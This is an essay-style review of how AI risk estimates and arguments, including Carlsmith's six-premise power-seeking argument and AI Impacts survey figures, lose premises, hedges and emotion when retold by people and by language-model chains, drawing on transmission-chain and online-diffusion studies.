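AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 percent, then removed people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question combined (1,489 answers), 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of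 at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

The popular claim is now closer to the evidence than it was in 2022, if it refers only to the researchers who responded and includes disempowerment. Those respondents probably underrepresent the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences and in the journals that AI Impacts used to find researchers.

The median doubled between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, but opinion may have shifted much less, since the mean rose by only about two points. If slightly under half of respondents say 10 percent or more and most of the rest say 5 or less, a few people changing their answers can move the median from 5 to 10. Some respondents may also have picked 10 percent because they had been hearing it for two years, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

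AI systems provide better evidence of such an echo. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the 2023 survey question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of them answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the human researchers in the survey. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18 percent of their explanations, and Kauk thinks their answers probably echo published polls. Someone who asks a chatbot how dangerous AI is may therefore get a number close to the one from the surveys without learning how much the researchers disagreed.

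## What happens to multi-step arguments in retelling

Retelling can damage an argument more than a statistic, because a listener needs every premise to judge whether the conclusion follows. When Bartlett's subjects retold arguments, they tended to drop the reasoning and keep only a conventional opinion. If AI risk arguments change in the same way, many people will hear that AI is dangerous, or that the danger is nonsense, without hearing why.

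### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out an argument that makes a good test case because he numbered its premises and estimated how likely they were. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research and persuasion, make plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. The argument is that by 2070:

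1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in these ways and do enormous damage, such as $1 trillion worth.
5. The problem will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
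6. This loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be.

Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith gave the first a probability of 65 percent, the second 80 percent and the third 40 percent, and put the chance that all six are true at about 5 percent. In 2022 he raised that last estimate to more than 10 percent.

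Leaving out premises can make a risk sound much higher. In Carlsmith's original estimate, the first three premises together have a probability of about 21 percent, so the overall figure of 5 percent implies a probability of about 24 percent for the last three if the first three are true. A retelling that omits the first three, and treats these systems as certain to arrive and hard to control, therefore describes a risk nearly five times as high as Carlsmith's.

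A conclusion can still be true if one of its premises is false. Carlsmith notes, for example, that people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. But someone who has heard only the conclusion cannot check whether it depends on a premise they would reject.

### An illustration of premise loss

Suppose each of the six premises has an 80 percent chance of surviving each retelling, and the conclusion has a 95 percent chance. These figures are invented because no chain experiment has measured the survival of premises and conclusions separately.

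| Retellings | Any one premise survives | All six premises survive | The conclusion survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 26% | 95% |
| 2 | 64% | 7% | 90% |
| 3 | 51% | 2% | 86% |

After three retellings, about three premises remain on average, so a listener is more likely to hear an argument with some premises missing than a conclusion with none. Much of the difference between the last two columns arises because six premises have to survive instead of one conclusion. Even if each premise were as likely to survive as the conclusion, all six would survive three retellings only 40 percent of the time.

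The 2 percent figure assumes that losing one premise doesn't make a teller more or less likely to lose another. If tellers instead remembered either the whole argument or none of it, all six premises would survive three retellings 51 percent of the time. If every teller remembered only four or five premises, the complete argument would never survive even one retelling, although each premise could still have an 80 percent chance of surviving it.

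The 2 percent and 86 percent figures also depend on the assumptions that every teller has the same chance of keeping a given item, whatever happened earlier in the chain, and that lost items never return. If tellers restored a missing premise half the time, all six premises would be present after three retellings about 14 percent of the time. The 95 percent chance of keeping the conclusion may also be too high, because some of Bartlett's subjects reversed the conclusion they were retelling.

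### Gist and exact wording

Fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, gives one reason why a conclusion might outlast its premises. According to the theory, people store an experience in two independent forms, a verbatim trace of the exact details and a gist trace of the meaning. *Developing a gist-extraction typology based on journalistic lead writing*, which applies the theory to news about food risks, gives the example of three rectangles measuring 30, 20 and 10 centimeters. The measurements are verbatim information, while "they get smaller from left to right" is gist.

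*Simulating denial increases false memory rates for abuse unrelated information* explains that verbatim traces fade faster than gist traces, and that people then use the gist to fill gaps in their memory. Someone who remembers only that Carlsmith thinks AI could take over may supply a reason that fits but isn't among his premises, such as AI hating people.

However, the gist of an argument can include how its parts relate to each other, not only its conclusion, just as the gist of the rectangles includes their order. A listener who understood why a system might seek power could forget Carlsmith's wording and still explain the reasoning. The theory therefore predicts that exact wording will disappear, but whether the premises disappear with it depends on how well the listener understood them.

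### Arguments that kept their force

*Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017) provides the strongest evidence that arguments can survive retelling. The study used a puzzle in which Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people answer that they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. The correct answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at John, who is unmarried, and if she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

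The researchers ran four chains of eight generations, with 423 people. After the first generation, each person tried the puzzle, read a correct argument from someone in the previous generation, gave a final answer and wrote an argument for it. People at the end of the chains were as likely to change their minds after reading an argument as people at the beginning, and as likely to write a complete argument afterwards. Many reworded what they had read, and some made it longer and clearer, which suggests that they understood the puzzle instead of memorizing the text.

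At every generation, the researchers passed on only complete arguments written by people who had started with the usual wrong answer. The chains therefore show that an argument can stay convincing through repeated rewording, but they don't show that people usually keep it complete. In a follow-up experiment, only 33 percent of the people who started with the wrong answer and read a complete argument both accepted it and wrote a complete one themselves. An ordinary chain, with one person at each step and no selection, would often have broken early.

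Claidière and colleagues also modeled why hearing an argument more than once matters. In the model, 10 percent of people work out the correct argument for themselves. Everyone else hears arguments from others, and those who hear a correct one have a 50 percent chance of accepting it and passing it on. About 18 percent of people end up with the correct argument if everyone else hears one argument, and about half do if they hear three.

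The correct answer spread poorly when people heard it without the reasoning behind it. When people learned that 45 out of 50 earlier participants had given the correct answer, nobody switched to it. When the experimenters themselves said what the correct answer was, 39 percent of those who had been wrong accepted it, but none of them mentioned the experimenters when they explained their answer. The researchers then gave other people the argument "The experimenters told us that was the right answer". Only four out of 28 changed their minds, and one repeated the argument.

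Mercier, Majima and colleagues (2019), in *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, found a similar problem with a perception task in the United States and Japan. Most participants adopted an expert's answer after seeing that the expert was reliable, but only a minority mentioned the expertise when they tried to pass the answer on. Other people, who only read about the expert's competence, were less willing to accept the answer.

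These results count against a general rule that conclusions outlast premises. An implausible conclusion may stop spreading soon after it loses its argument. People don't need the argument if they already find the conclusion plausible, which could explain why conventional opinions remained in Bartlett's chains. Claidière and colleagues suggest other reasons for the difference: Bartlett's arguments were fairly long and not particularly relevant to his subjects, who had to memorize them rather than convince anyone.

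### When a listener can rebuild a missing premise

In the follow-up experiment, Claidière and colleagues gave some people an incomplete argument, such as a remark that Linda's marital status made no difference. Incomplete arguments convinced 22 percent of those who had been wrong, compared with 50 percent for complete ones. Of the 26 people convinced by an incomplete argument, 18 (69 percent) went on to write out the full reasoning, about the same share as among those convinced by a complete argument. The 26 may have been better than average at such puzzles, since they had to work out the reasoning from a hint.

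Participants could rebuild the argument because each of them read the facts about Paul, Linda and John in the puzzle itself, so only the reasoning depended on retelling. They also had only two cases to check, since Linda had to be either married or unmarried. A listener can generally restore a missing step if it follows from facts they still have or from something everyone in the conversation knows.

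Listeners can almost reconstruct Carlsmith's sixth premise from the conclusion, because most people who hear that humanity could permanently lose power to machines will see why that would be a catastrophe. They could perhaps guess the second premise too, since companies have obvious reasons to build capable systems. But they can't infer the 2070 deadline, the 40 percent, or the technical evidence behind the third premise, which concerns how hard it is to control an AI system's goals.

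It is also hard to know which AI risk argument to rebuild, whereas the marriage puzzle had only one correct argument. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives ten arguments for roughly the same conclusion. In one of them, AI works as intended but gives some people the power to create a future that most others would consider catastrophic. Someone who has heard only that AI could be catastrophic might reconstruct that argument, or a mixture of several, and attribute it to Carlsmith.

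### Two hypotheses about compression

*You Get About Five Words*, an essay that many AI safety writers cite, proposes that less of an argument gets through when more people need to act on the same message. It estimates that one colleague could hear about 4.3 million words over a year of daily conversation. Ten people might read a few books, and a thousand might read one blog post. With many thousands, only about five words will get through. The author warns that "all numbers are made up and/or sketchily sourced", so the essay is best read as a hypothesis.

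In the comments on the essay, one writer listed very short summaries of longer pieces. One of them, "Default AI destroys all value", keeps the conclusion but omits every premise, except that the word "default" hints at the condition that nobody acts to prevent this. The writer thought the central problem was to make short phrases that could stand in for longer explanations when necessary.

Transmission chains measure loss over successive retellings, while the essay's hypothesis is about how much a large group will read and remember in common, even if everyone receives the original text. To compare the two, an experimenter would have to vary audience size and the number of retellings separately.

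The other hypothesis, called the fidelity model, comes from organizers in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. On this view, how much of an idea survives depends on the medium. A long conversation leaves room for detail and lets a speaker correct misunderstandings, while a heated argument on social media does neither. Some organizers concluded that they should rely less on the mass media and more on books, podcasts and meetings. Critics agree that the medium matters but reject the conclusion that a movement should stay off social media, because other people will describe its ideas there anyway, probably less accurately.

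Another experiment by Claidière and colleagues gives the model some support. They put 226 students into 12 groups to solve the marriage puzzle and a similar one about prices. In six groups, students could discuss their answers with their neighbors, and in the other six they could only show them. The correct answer spread quickly through the groups that talked, even when only two students out of 14 had it at first, but not through the silent ones. One group in which nobody had found the answer stayed wrong. But a single written argument convinced many people in the online experiments, so conversation isn't essential. Short texts may therefore be more persuasive than the model predicts, at least for an argument that fits into two or three sentences.

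### Lost premises and replaced premises

People also leave premises out on purpose. *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x risk* proposes focusing on the danger of extinction when recruiting people to work on it. One commenter thought it reasonable to move away from philosophical arguments about the long-term future. If the danger is large enough to matter to people alive today, the case for reducing it can be complete without those arguments.

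*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) describes a larger change. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* focused on the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. According to Adamczewski, Bostrom also assumed that AI would probably improve in a sudden jump. This assumption supported the claims that one system could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, that people couldn't solve the problem by trial and error, and that a system might behave well until it was strong enough to turn on them. Together, these ideas led to the conclusion that an existential catastrophe was likely.

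Later writers dropped the assumption that AI would improve in a sudden jump. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace argued that even if AI improves gradually, misaligned systems used throughout the economy could eventually leave human values with little influence. Others pointed to dangers unrelated to alignment, such as misuse, war between great powers and competition that wears away human values.

If retelling had just dropped the sudden jump, the claims that rested on it would probably have remained, unsupported. Someone might still say that humanity will get no second chance without explaining why people couldn't learn from the failures of weaker systems. Christiano and Grace instead gave a different reason for concern, and Adamczewski thinks they left open whether the harm would count as existential. He also says the dangers unrelated to alignment are rarely existential in scale. Deliberate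 revision is a better explanation than drift when the conclusion changes to fit the new premises.

Both can happen at once, however. Adamczewski found that writers had generally made the newer arguments in less detail, and that it wasn't always clear which ones motivated people. A reader may then be unable to tell a new argument from an old one with a step missing. Writers can avoid this by recording what they change. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises in a table and states that they are "not identical". Its claim about power-seeking, for instance, omits Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold. Someone repeating the argument in conversation is unlikely to mention such a change.

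The arguments in circulation can also change without anyone changing their mind. A commenter on Adamczewski's post suggested that many people already worried about misuse in 2010, but that the AI safety community only later came to include them. Richard Ngo noticed how varied people's reasons were at a single conference, and in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) he counted at least six arguments that a person could accept independently. He considered whether the apparent shift was only a change of emphasis, because readers had misinterpreted the original arguments or their proponents had overemphasized some points. He doubted that any single explanation accounted for the whole shift.

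Carlsmith thinks the shift is smaller than it looks. He grants that some arguments have changed but says the basic idea has stayed fairly constant: advanced AI agents would be very powerful, and if their goals were wrong, they might have reasons to take power from humans. He doesn't think this idea depends on a sudden jump. Adamczewski considers a jump essential to Bostrom's conclusion that catastrophe is likely, but that conclusion is stronger than Carlsmith's claim, so the two accounts are compatible.

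## Chains made of language models

A language model can replace the people in a transmission chain. The experimenter gives it a text and an instruction such as "summarize this", passes the output to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and repeats. These chains matter partly because models now do some of the retelling. One may condense a news report and another rewrite it before anyone reads it. Researchers also use models as cheap substitutes for human subjects. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of that practice, covered 576 simulations of social behavior in 350 papers.

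Unlike Bartlett's subjects, who wrote from memory, a model can refer to the whole incoming message as it writes. If a detail is missing from its version, the model left it out rather than forgot it. A machine chain and a human chain could therefore end with the same message for different reasons.

### What an early ChatGPT model kept

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT the materials from five experiments on people. They asked the model for a shorter version and allowed it to omit information. For each experiment, they ran five chains of three steps and measured how much of each kind of content survived.

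The model tended to preserve the same kinds of content that people do. Threats, such as a warning that a running shoe's strap could cause sprained ankles, survived at a rate about 52 percentage points higher than other statements about a product. Social information survived at a rate about 32 points higher than other information, and negative events at a rate about 12 points higher than positive events. The model also tended to retell ambiguous events as bad ones. For example, a man who took an old woman's bag became a thief. Acerbi and Stubbersfield think the model picked up these tendencies from its training text, which people had written and passed on.

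The model's results differed slightly from the human results. Its preference for social information was mostly a preference for gossip, whereas people had remembered ordinary social information just as well as gossip. Most of the change also came in the first step, so a single summary was enough to produce the biases.

Each experiment used only five short chains and usually one story, so the results may not extend to other stories. The model's training text may also have included the published experiments. Acerbi and Stubbersfield did not test other instructions, and they warned that the results might not hold for later models.

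### One hundred steps with Gemini

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran much longer chains with a newer model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. They started 100 chains of 100 steps from each text. At every step, they told the model to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent. At the end, the model rewrote the last message for a human reader.

The first text was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to spend $4.7 million on its libraries. Of the 26 details the researchers tracked, an average of about nine survived, in a message of about 50 words. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain, while quotations, percentages and hedges had half-lives of one to three steps.

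Hedges had a half-life of one step, so about half disappeared in the first relay. Ghafouri and Ferrara call this certainty inflation, because a claim sounds more definite without its hedge. However, only two of the 26 details were hedges: a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase" and a statement that the mayor "acknowledged concerns". Claims had the same half-life, so a hedge may often have disappeared along with the claim it qualified, which wouldn't make anything sound more certain. To demonstrate certainty inflation, the researchers would need to count the messages that kept a claim but dropped its hedge.

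About 200 people then read either the original article or a relayed version and answered four factual questions. They got 81 percent right with the original and 42 percent with the relayed version. Of those who read the relayed version, 88 percent knew how many residents supported the plan and 78 percent knew what it would cost, but only 2 percent knew how many jobs it would create and 1 percent could name the councilman who opposed it. So although percentages generally disappeared quickly, the most prominent one survived, as the 10 percent figure did in popular versions of the AI Impacts survey.

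### Convergence on moderate certainty

Ghafouri and Ferrara tested more directly how certainty changes, using ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight. The texts gave the same facts in wording that ranged from very tentative to absolute. Their initial scores ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness. After 100 steps, the scores were within 0.6 points of one another, close to 4.4.

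This is better evidence of an attractor than the human chains about triclosan or nuclear energy, because the texts started on both sides of the end point. Griffiths and Kalish predicted similar convergence for learners with the same prior, and copies of one model are about as alike as learners can be. But nobody measured the model's prior separately or predicted 4.4 in advance.

The most assertive texts moved 2.27 points on average and the most hedged 1.70, which Ghafouri and Ferrara interpret as a stronger penalty for overconfidence. A simpler explanation is that the assertive texts had further to move, since the highest started 2.8 points from 4.4 and the lowest 2.0 points from it.

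If the same happens to risk messages, retelling could make a cautious estimate sound firmer and an extreme warning sound more tentative, regardless of how good the evidence is.

Readers rated the relayed versions as more credible than the originals. On a seven-point scale, credibility rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for a hedged text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for an assertive one. However, the researchers had written the originals to sound unusually hesitant or certain, so readers may have preferred more normal prose. Readers were no more willing to use sweeteners after reading the relayed versions.

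### Competing arguments

AI risk arguments often appear alongside objections, so it matters whether the different views in a text survive retelling. One of Ghafouri and Ferrara's texts described three views on how organizations should handle personal data. On average, fewer than one of the three survived 100 steps. The share of messages that acknowledged a trade-off fell from 100 to 59 percent, and descriptions of what different people believe were replaced by frameworks and principles. A view counted as present only if at least two of its keywords appeared, so some views may have survived in other words.

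Two more texts each contained four arguments, a strong and a weak one on each side. Strong arguments were defined as ones that come readily to mind and that people find persuasive. One text was about allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes, and the other was about inviting a controversial speaker to a university. The researchers listed eight key concepts for each argument and counted how many remained. Strong arguments kept 25 percent of their concepts and weak ones 14 percent. Arguments for and against the proposals survived about equally well.

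The strong arguments had little or no advantage when the model relayed each argument alone. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that competition for space weakens the retention of weak arguments. Some individual results fit this. For example, an environmental argument for apartments kept 34 percent of its concepts when relayed alone but only 14 percent when relayed with the others. Across all eight arguments, however, the effect of competition on weak arguments was not statistically distinguishable from its effect on strong ones (p = 0.13).

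Even strong arguments lost about three-quarters of their key concepts, so an argument with six premises, like Carlsmith's, might not stay intact when retold. But counting concepts doesn't show whether the reasoning still works. Arguments about the marriage puzzle stayed convincing after people reworded them.

### Emotion

Ghafouri and Ferrara studied emotion with social media posts about leaving a job and moving to a new city. They wrote the same news at five levels of intensity and had a language model rate the results from 1 to 7. Over 100 steps, the most intense post's rating fell from 6.75 to 3.65, and the next most intense post's rating fell from 5.05 to 1.50.

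A separate set of posts expressed five emotions. The table shows how often the rating model still identified the original emotion after 100 steps and after the final rewrite for a human reader.

| Original emotion | After 100 steps | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

The anxiety in the posts lasted through 100 steps between language models, then usually disappeared when a model rewrote the post once for people. More than half of the anxious posts became hopeful. If the same happened to a warning, its readers could come away less worried than its author intended. But these posts were about a new job, and a model that turns worry about a career into encouragement may not do the same with a warning about a contaminated river.

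The rating model had to choose one of the five emotions, so it assigned one even to a post that had become almost neutral.

The loss of disgust contrasts with the human experiments in which urban legends survived better the more disgusting they were. Psychologists commonly class disgust as a basic emotion, which counts against Ghafouri and Ferrara's suggestion that relaying preserves simple emotions but not complex ones. The difference in material may explain more of the contrast, since moral revulsion about a job is quite different from disgust at maggots in a burger.

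### Why one model favored threats and the other muted emotion

The two studies seem to disagree about whether models make messages more or less alarming. They differ in several ways that could explain this.

| | Acerbi and Stubbersfield | Ghafouri and Ferrara |
|---|---|---|
| Model | ChatGPT, January 2023 | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
| Instruction | Make the story shorter and omit information if necessary | Share the important parts with the next AI agent |
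| Chains | 5 chains of 3 steps per experiment | 100 chains of 100 steps per text |
| Relevant material | Product dangers and unpleasant events | Emotional posts about changing jobs |
| Measure | Share of the content that survived | Ratings of emotion by a language model |

The best explanation for the difference between ChatGPT's tendency to keep threats and Gemini's muting of emotion is that the studies measured different things. The same summary can do both, keeping a threat while losing the emotion around it. For example, "The strap can cause sprained ankles" states a threat in calm language. A model that kept this sentence but dropped everything pleasant about the shoe would raise the message signal without using emotional language.

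Ghafouri and Ferrara did not test whether warnings survive better than other facts. Their closest example was the argument that a controversial speaker could lead to violence on campus. It kept 29 percent of its key concepts when it competed with other arguments, slightly more than the average for strong arguments. People who read the relayed text rated safety as more important than those who read the original (4.43 compared with 4.00 out of 5), though the two groups' support for inviting the speaker did not reliably differ. This is only one argument, but it gives no sign that the newer model plays down danger.

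The instructions may have contributed too. Most of the fall in anxiety came when Gemini received a new instruction that asked for a message to a human reader. *The PIMMUR Principles* repeated an earlier study of 15-step chains that told models to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". Without this phrase, the messages drifted away from the original significantly faster. The paper found no reliable difference between giving no instruction about accuracy and telling the models to be as inaccurate as possible (p = 0.079), but this doesn't show that the two had the same effect. It measured only similarity in meaning, which falls whether a message becomes more frightening or more reassuring.

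In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. Errors accumulated faster when the other language was Thai than when it was French. Stricter instructions reduced errors, as did lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

One of Mohamed and colleagues' Thai chains began with a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. By the tenth round, a bus was fined instead, and by the fiftieth, a rock had hit the bus and caused an explosion. The story became more dangerous, but probably because translation errors accumulated, not because the model was biased toward threats. The researchers chose this chain as an illustration and did not measure how often errors made stories more alarming.

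The wording of the instructions can change the results of a machine chain, but it is less clear whether wording explains the difference between ChatGPT and Gemini. Both instructions asked the model to select from a text, and there is no obvious reason why a request for "the important parts" would lead it to omit a threat.

The effect of changing the model is harder to assess because neither study ran both models on the same texts. Acerbi and Stubbersfield expected most of the biases to persist in later versions of ChatGPT, since developers were unlikely to consider them harmful. Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that training a model to be helpful makes it more positive, but they tested only one model. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) found that attractors depended on the model, its size, the initial text and the instructions. It also found stronger attractors for toxicity than for length,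 so a chain may settle on a particular tone more readily than on a particular length.

Chain length is a less likely explanation, because most of the changes came early in both studies. An experimenter could separate the effects of model and wording by giving the 2023 stories to an old model and a new one under both instructions, then measuring the content and emotion of every summary.

### Summaries of summaries

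Shortening a message once may do less harm than shortening it repeatedly. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, separated the two in an experiment with six models. In each chain, eight copies of a model took turns playing one round of a game with hidden rules, each leaving the next player a note of up to 300 characters. The chains learned more slowly than a single copy that played all eight rounds and kept its full history.

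Liu then let each writer read the complete record of earlier rounds, not just the last note, while keeping the 300-character limit. The comparison used the games in which each model's chains had lost the most. Access to the full record recovered 82 percent of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 70 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol, the two strongest models. Most of their loss therefore came from writing summaries of summaries. Asking writers to record their evidence or revise the previous note helped much less.

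Correct facts usually survived from one note to the next, 87 to 89 percent of the time for the two strongest models. A fact missing from one note appeared in the next only about 15 percent of the time. False statements were fairly rare, but the next writer was more likely to repeat one than to correct it.

These notes contained rules that the models had worked out for themselves, so the percentages may not apply to warnings. But the comparison suggests that anyone who uses AI to summarize a risk report several times should start each summary from the report itself. Access to the original articles also reduced factual errors in Jagiello and Hills's human chains.

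Liu's chains of language models did worse than the human chains in a 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues. In that experiment, people who left messages for one another learned video games about as fast as individuals with unlimited attempts. But Liu changed the starting situation every round, so players couldn't just pass on a route that had worked. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people are better than models at passing on what they have learned.

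### How far the results apply to people

If a message changes in a chain of language models, the change can happen without forgetting or any wish to impress a listener, but those factors may still matter when people do the retelling. If a person and a model both drop a reassurance, the person may have forgotten it or thought that a warning would sound more knowledgeable, while the model may be reproducing a pattern in its training text.

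A large number of chains can also make a result seem to apply more widely than it does. A hundred chains made from the same model are like a hundred chains in which one person plays every part. They let us estimate precisely what that model does with a particular text and instruction, but they leave out the differences between people, which Navarro and colleagues found can change where a chain ends.

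Models may also recognize the experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* showed six recent models the instructions from the simulations and asked what each study was testing. The models identified the aim in 65 percent of cases, compared with 51 percent for older models in a smaller review. A model that recognizes the game of Telephone could produce the distortions it has read about. The six models also judged about half the instructions to be steering the simulation toward a particular result, although they agreed only moderately with human reviewers.

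These problems matter much less in studies of how language models themselves change text. *The PIMMUR Principles* exempts such studies from its requirements, and Ghafouri and Ferrara's results are direct evidence of how Gemini behaves under their instructions. None of the chains described here began with an AI risk argument, but running one that did would be cheap. Researchers could also use models to try out texts and scoring methods before recruiting people, as long as they treated the models' results as predictions to check with human participants.

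Many messages will pass through both people and machines. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes chains in which people and AI systems handle different stages of writing a story. In a similar chain for warnings, a person could read an AI summary of a warning and describe it to a friend. That would show whether people put back the emotion the model removed and whether they notice missing reassurances.

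## How messages spread outside the laboratory

Everyday communication differs from a transmission chain in several ways. Some could make messages drift more, but most should make them drift less.

| Difference from a linear chain | Likely effect on drift | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People choose what to pass on | Stronger or weaker | Alarming versions may spread further than mild ones, but people may also keep doubtful claims to themselves. |
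| Listeners ask questions | Weaker | Tellers can restore details that they remember but left out. |
| People hear several versions | Weaker, if the versions are independent | One teller may include what another left out. |
| People copy or link to the original | Much weaker | The wording survives, although some people read only the comment above the link. |
| One source reaches many people | Weaker | Fewer people have to retell the message, but a mistake at the source reaches everyone. |

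Suppose each retelling has a 50 percent chance of including a reassurance from the original. Someone who talks to three friends who have each read the original has an 88 percent chance of hearing the reassurance. But if all three friends heard the news from one person who left it out, none of them can pass it on. Hearing the same alarming story from three people can therefore feel like confirmation even when all three are repeating one person's version.

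### Retelling a story and choosing to share it

In *From Storytelling to Facebook*, Acerbi tested whether the content that survives retelling is also what people choose to share online. He wrote three short stories, each in two versions that differed in one detail. The detail was negative, threatening or disgusting in one version and neutral in the other. In a story about a hospital outbreak, for example, people could catch the disease from contaminated feces in the toilets in the disgusting version and by touch in the neutral one.

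In the first experiment, 1,080 people in Britain retold the stories in three-person chains, with 60 chains for each version. In the second, another 1,200 people read the stories and said whether they would share them. Half imagined posting anonymously on a large network such as Reddit, and half imagined sharing with friends.

| Content | Retelling | Sharing anonymously | Sharing with friends |
|---|---|---|---|
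| Negative | Advantage | Advantage | Advantage |
| Threatening | Advantage | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Disgusting | No reliable difference | Slight disadvantage | No reliable difference |

The negative detail nearly doubled the odds that someone would share the story. Acerbi suggests that content biases may be stronger in retelling than in sharing, because the special detail helped in two of three comparisons for retelling but only two of six for sharing. Counting significant results this way doesn't test whether the effects differ. The estimated effects of threat on sharing were also positive, but too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a moderate one.

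The result for threats also depends on what the researcher counts. The main analysis counted every piece of information in a story, on the assumption that one attractive detail makes the whole story more memorable. When Acerbi counted only the detail that differed between versions, threats had no advantage, but disgust did. Negative content had an advantage either way. However, there was only one negative story, and participants rated its two versions further apart than those of the other stories.

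People said they would share 27 percent of the stories they read if posting anonymously and 18 percent if sharing with friends. The question was hypothetical, but the low percentages show how much selection a transmission chain leaves out by requiring every participant to pass something on.

### How many steps a message travels

Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, traced about a billion cascades on Twitter. Each cascade began when someone posted a link to a news story, video, picture or petition between July 2011 and June 2012. About 99 percent of the posts came from the people who started the cascades or from their immediate followers.

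That figure doesn't show how far popular messages travel, because it covers all cascades, and most of those were single posts that nobody reposted. The average cascade contained only 1.3 posts, so more than three-quarters of all the posts were starting posts. Goel and colleagues therefore looked separately at the cascades with at least 100 posts, about one in 4,000.

They calculated the structural virality of these cascades, which is the average number of steps between any two people in a cascade. If 100 people repost the same person, it is about 2, because almost every pair is connected through that person. In a ten-person transmission chain, it is about 3.7. Even among cascades of 10,000 posts or more, the median for pictures and videos was below 3, so their popularity came mainly from a few accounts with many followers. Petitions had a median between 7 and 8, roughly the same as a branching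 tree three or four generations deep. News was in between, with a median of about 3 for cascades of 100 posts and somewhat less than 8 for the largest.

Broadcasting leaves less opportunity for changes to build up over many retellings, but it makes the broadcaster's own version much more important. If a newspaper drops a condition from a risk estimate, all its readers get the estimate without it.

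The Twitter figures are a limited guide to how often people retell things. Everyone in a cascade posted the same link, so the researchers measured how far content traveled, not how it changed. They also counted someone as the start of a new cascade if nobody that person followed had already posted the link. Someone who posted an article after hearing about it from a colleague in person would therefore look like an original source. Social media feeds have also changed since 2012 and now show people many posts from accounts they don't follow.

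### Changes in copied text

Before Facebook had a share function, people passed on status updates by copying and pasting them, and could change the text as they did so. *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento and colleagues, 2014) followed 4,087 of these messages through more than 460 million copies. One began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care" and asked readers to post it as their own status. People changed this message in 11 percent of copies. At that rate, about 31 percent of the copies ten steps from the original would still match it exactly. The messages generally moved further from their original text with each step.

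Most of these changes seem to have had little effect on how well a version spread. The popularity of different versions closely fitted a model in which every copy has the same chance of being copied again. An attractor would be expected to draw the messages toward one best version, but they did not settle on one. That may be because copying and pasting doesn't require people to remember or even understand a message, so their expectations have less chance to reshape it.

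Some people rewrote the messages to suit their own views or circumstances. Adamic and colleagues scored users' politics from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). People who posted the health care version averaged −0.87, while those who posted a version in which "Obamacare" rations health care averaged 0.96. Copies of a warning about an abducted child kept the same car and license plate, which made the warning look authentic, but named different places, including towns in Kentucky and Canada. This made the location unreliable, though people would need it to act on the warning.

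*The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) points out that people now have less reason to copy text by hand because they can share a post instead. A shared post should therefore change less than these messages did, although the person sharing it can still change how others understand it by adding a comment.

### Summaries of medical research

News about research often goes through several summaries, from a paper to a press release to an article to a post. Each summary is shorter than the last, so it is hard to tell whether errors come from the lack of space or from working with someone else's summary. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, separated these two causes in an experiment, much as Liu later did with language models.

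The experiment started with the abstracts of 16 medical papers, each about 2,000 characters long. In the chains, online workers shortened one another's summaries in five steps, down to 64 characters. Other workers wrote summaries of the same lengths directly from the abstracts. Participants could look at the text while writing, so forgetting had little effect.

Summaries of summaries were less accurate than direct summaries, especially about the paper's conclusion. They gave the conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than direct summaries of the same length. One abstract reported that coffee drinkers were more likely to die during the study, but less likely once the researchers accounted for smoking and other factors. The last summary in one chain contradicted this finding.

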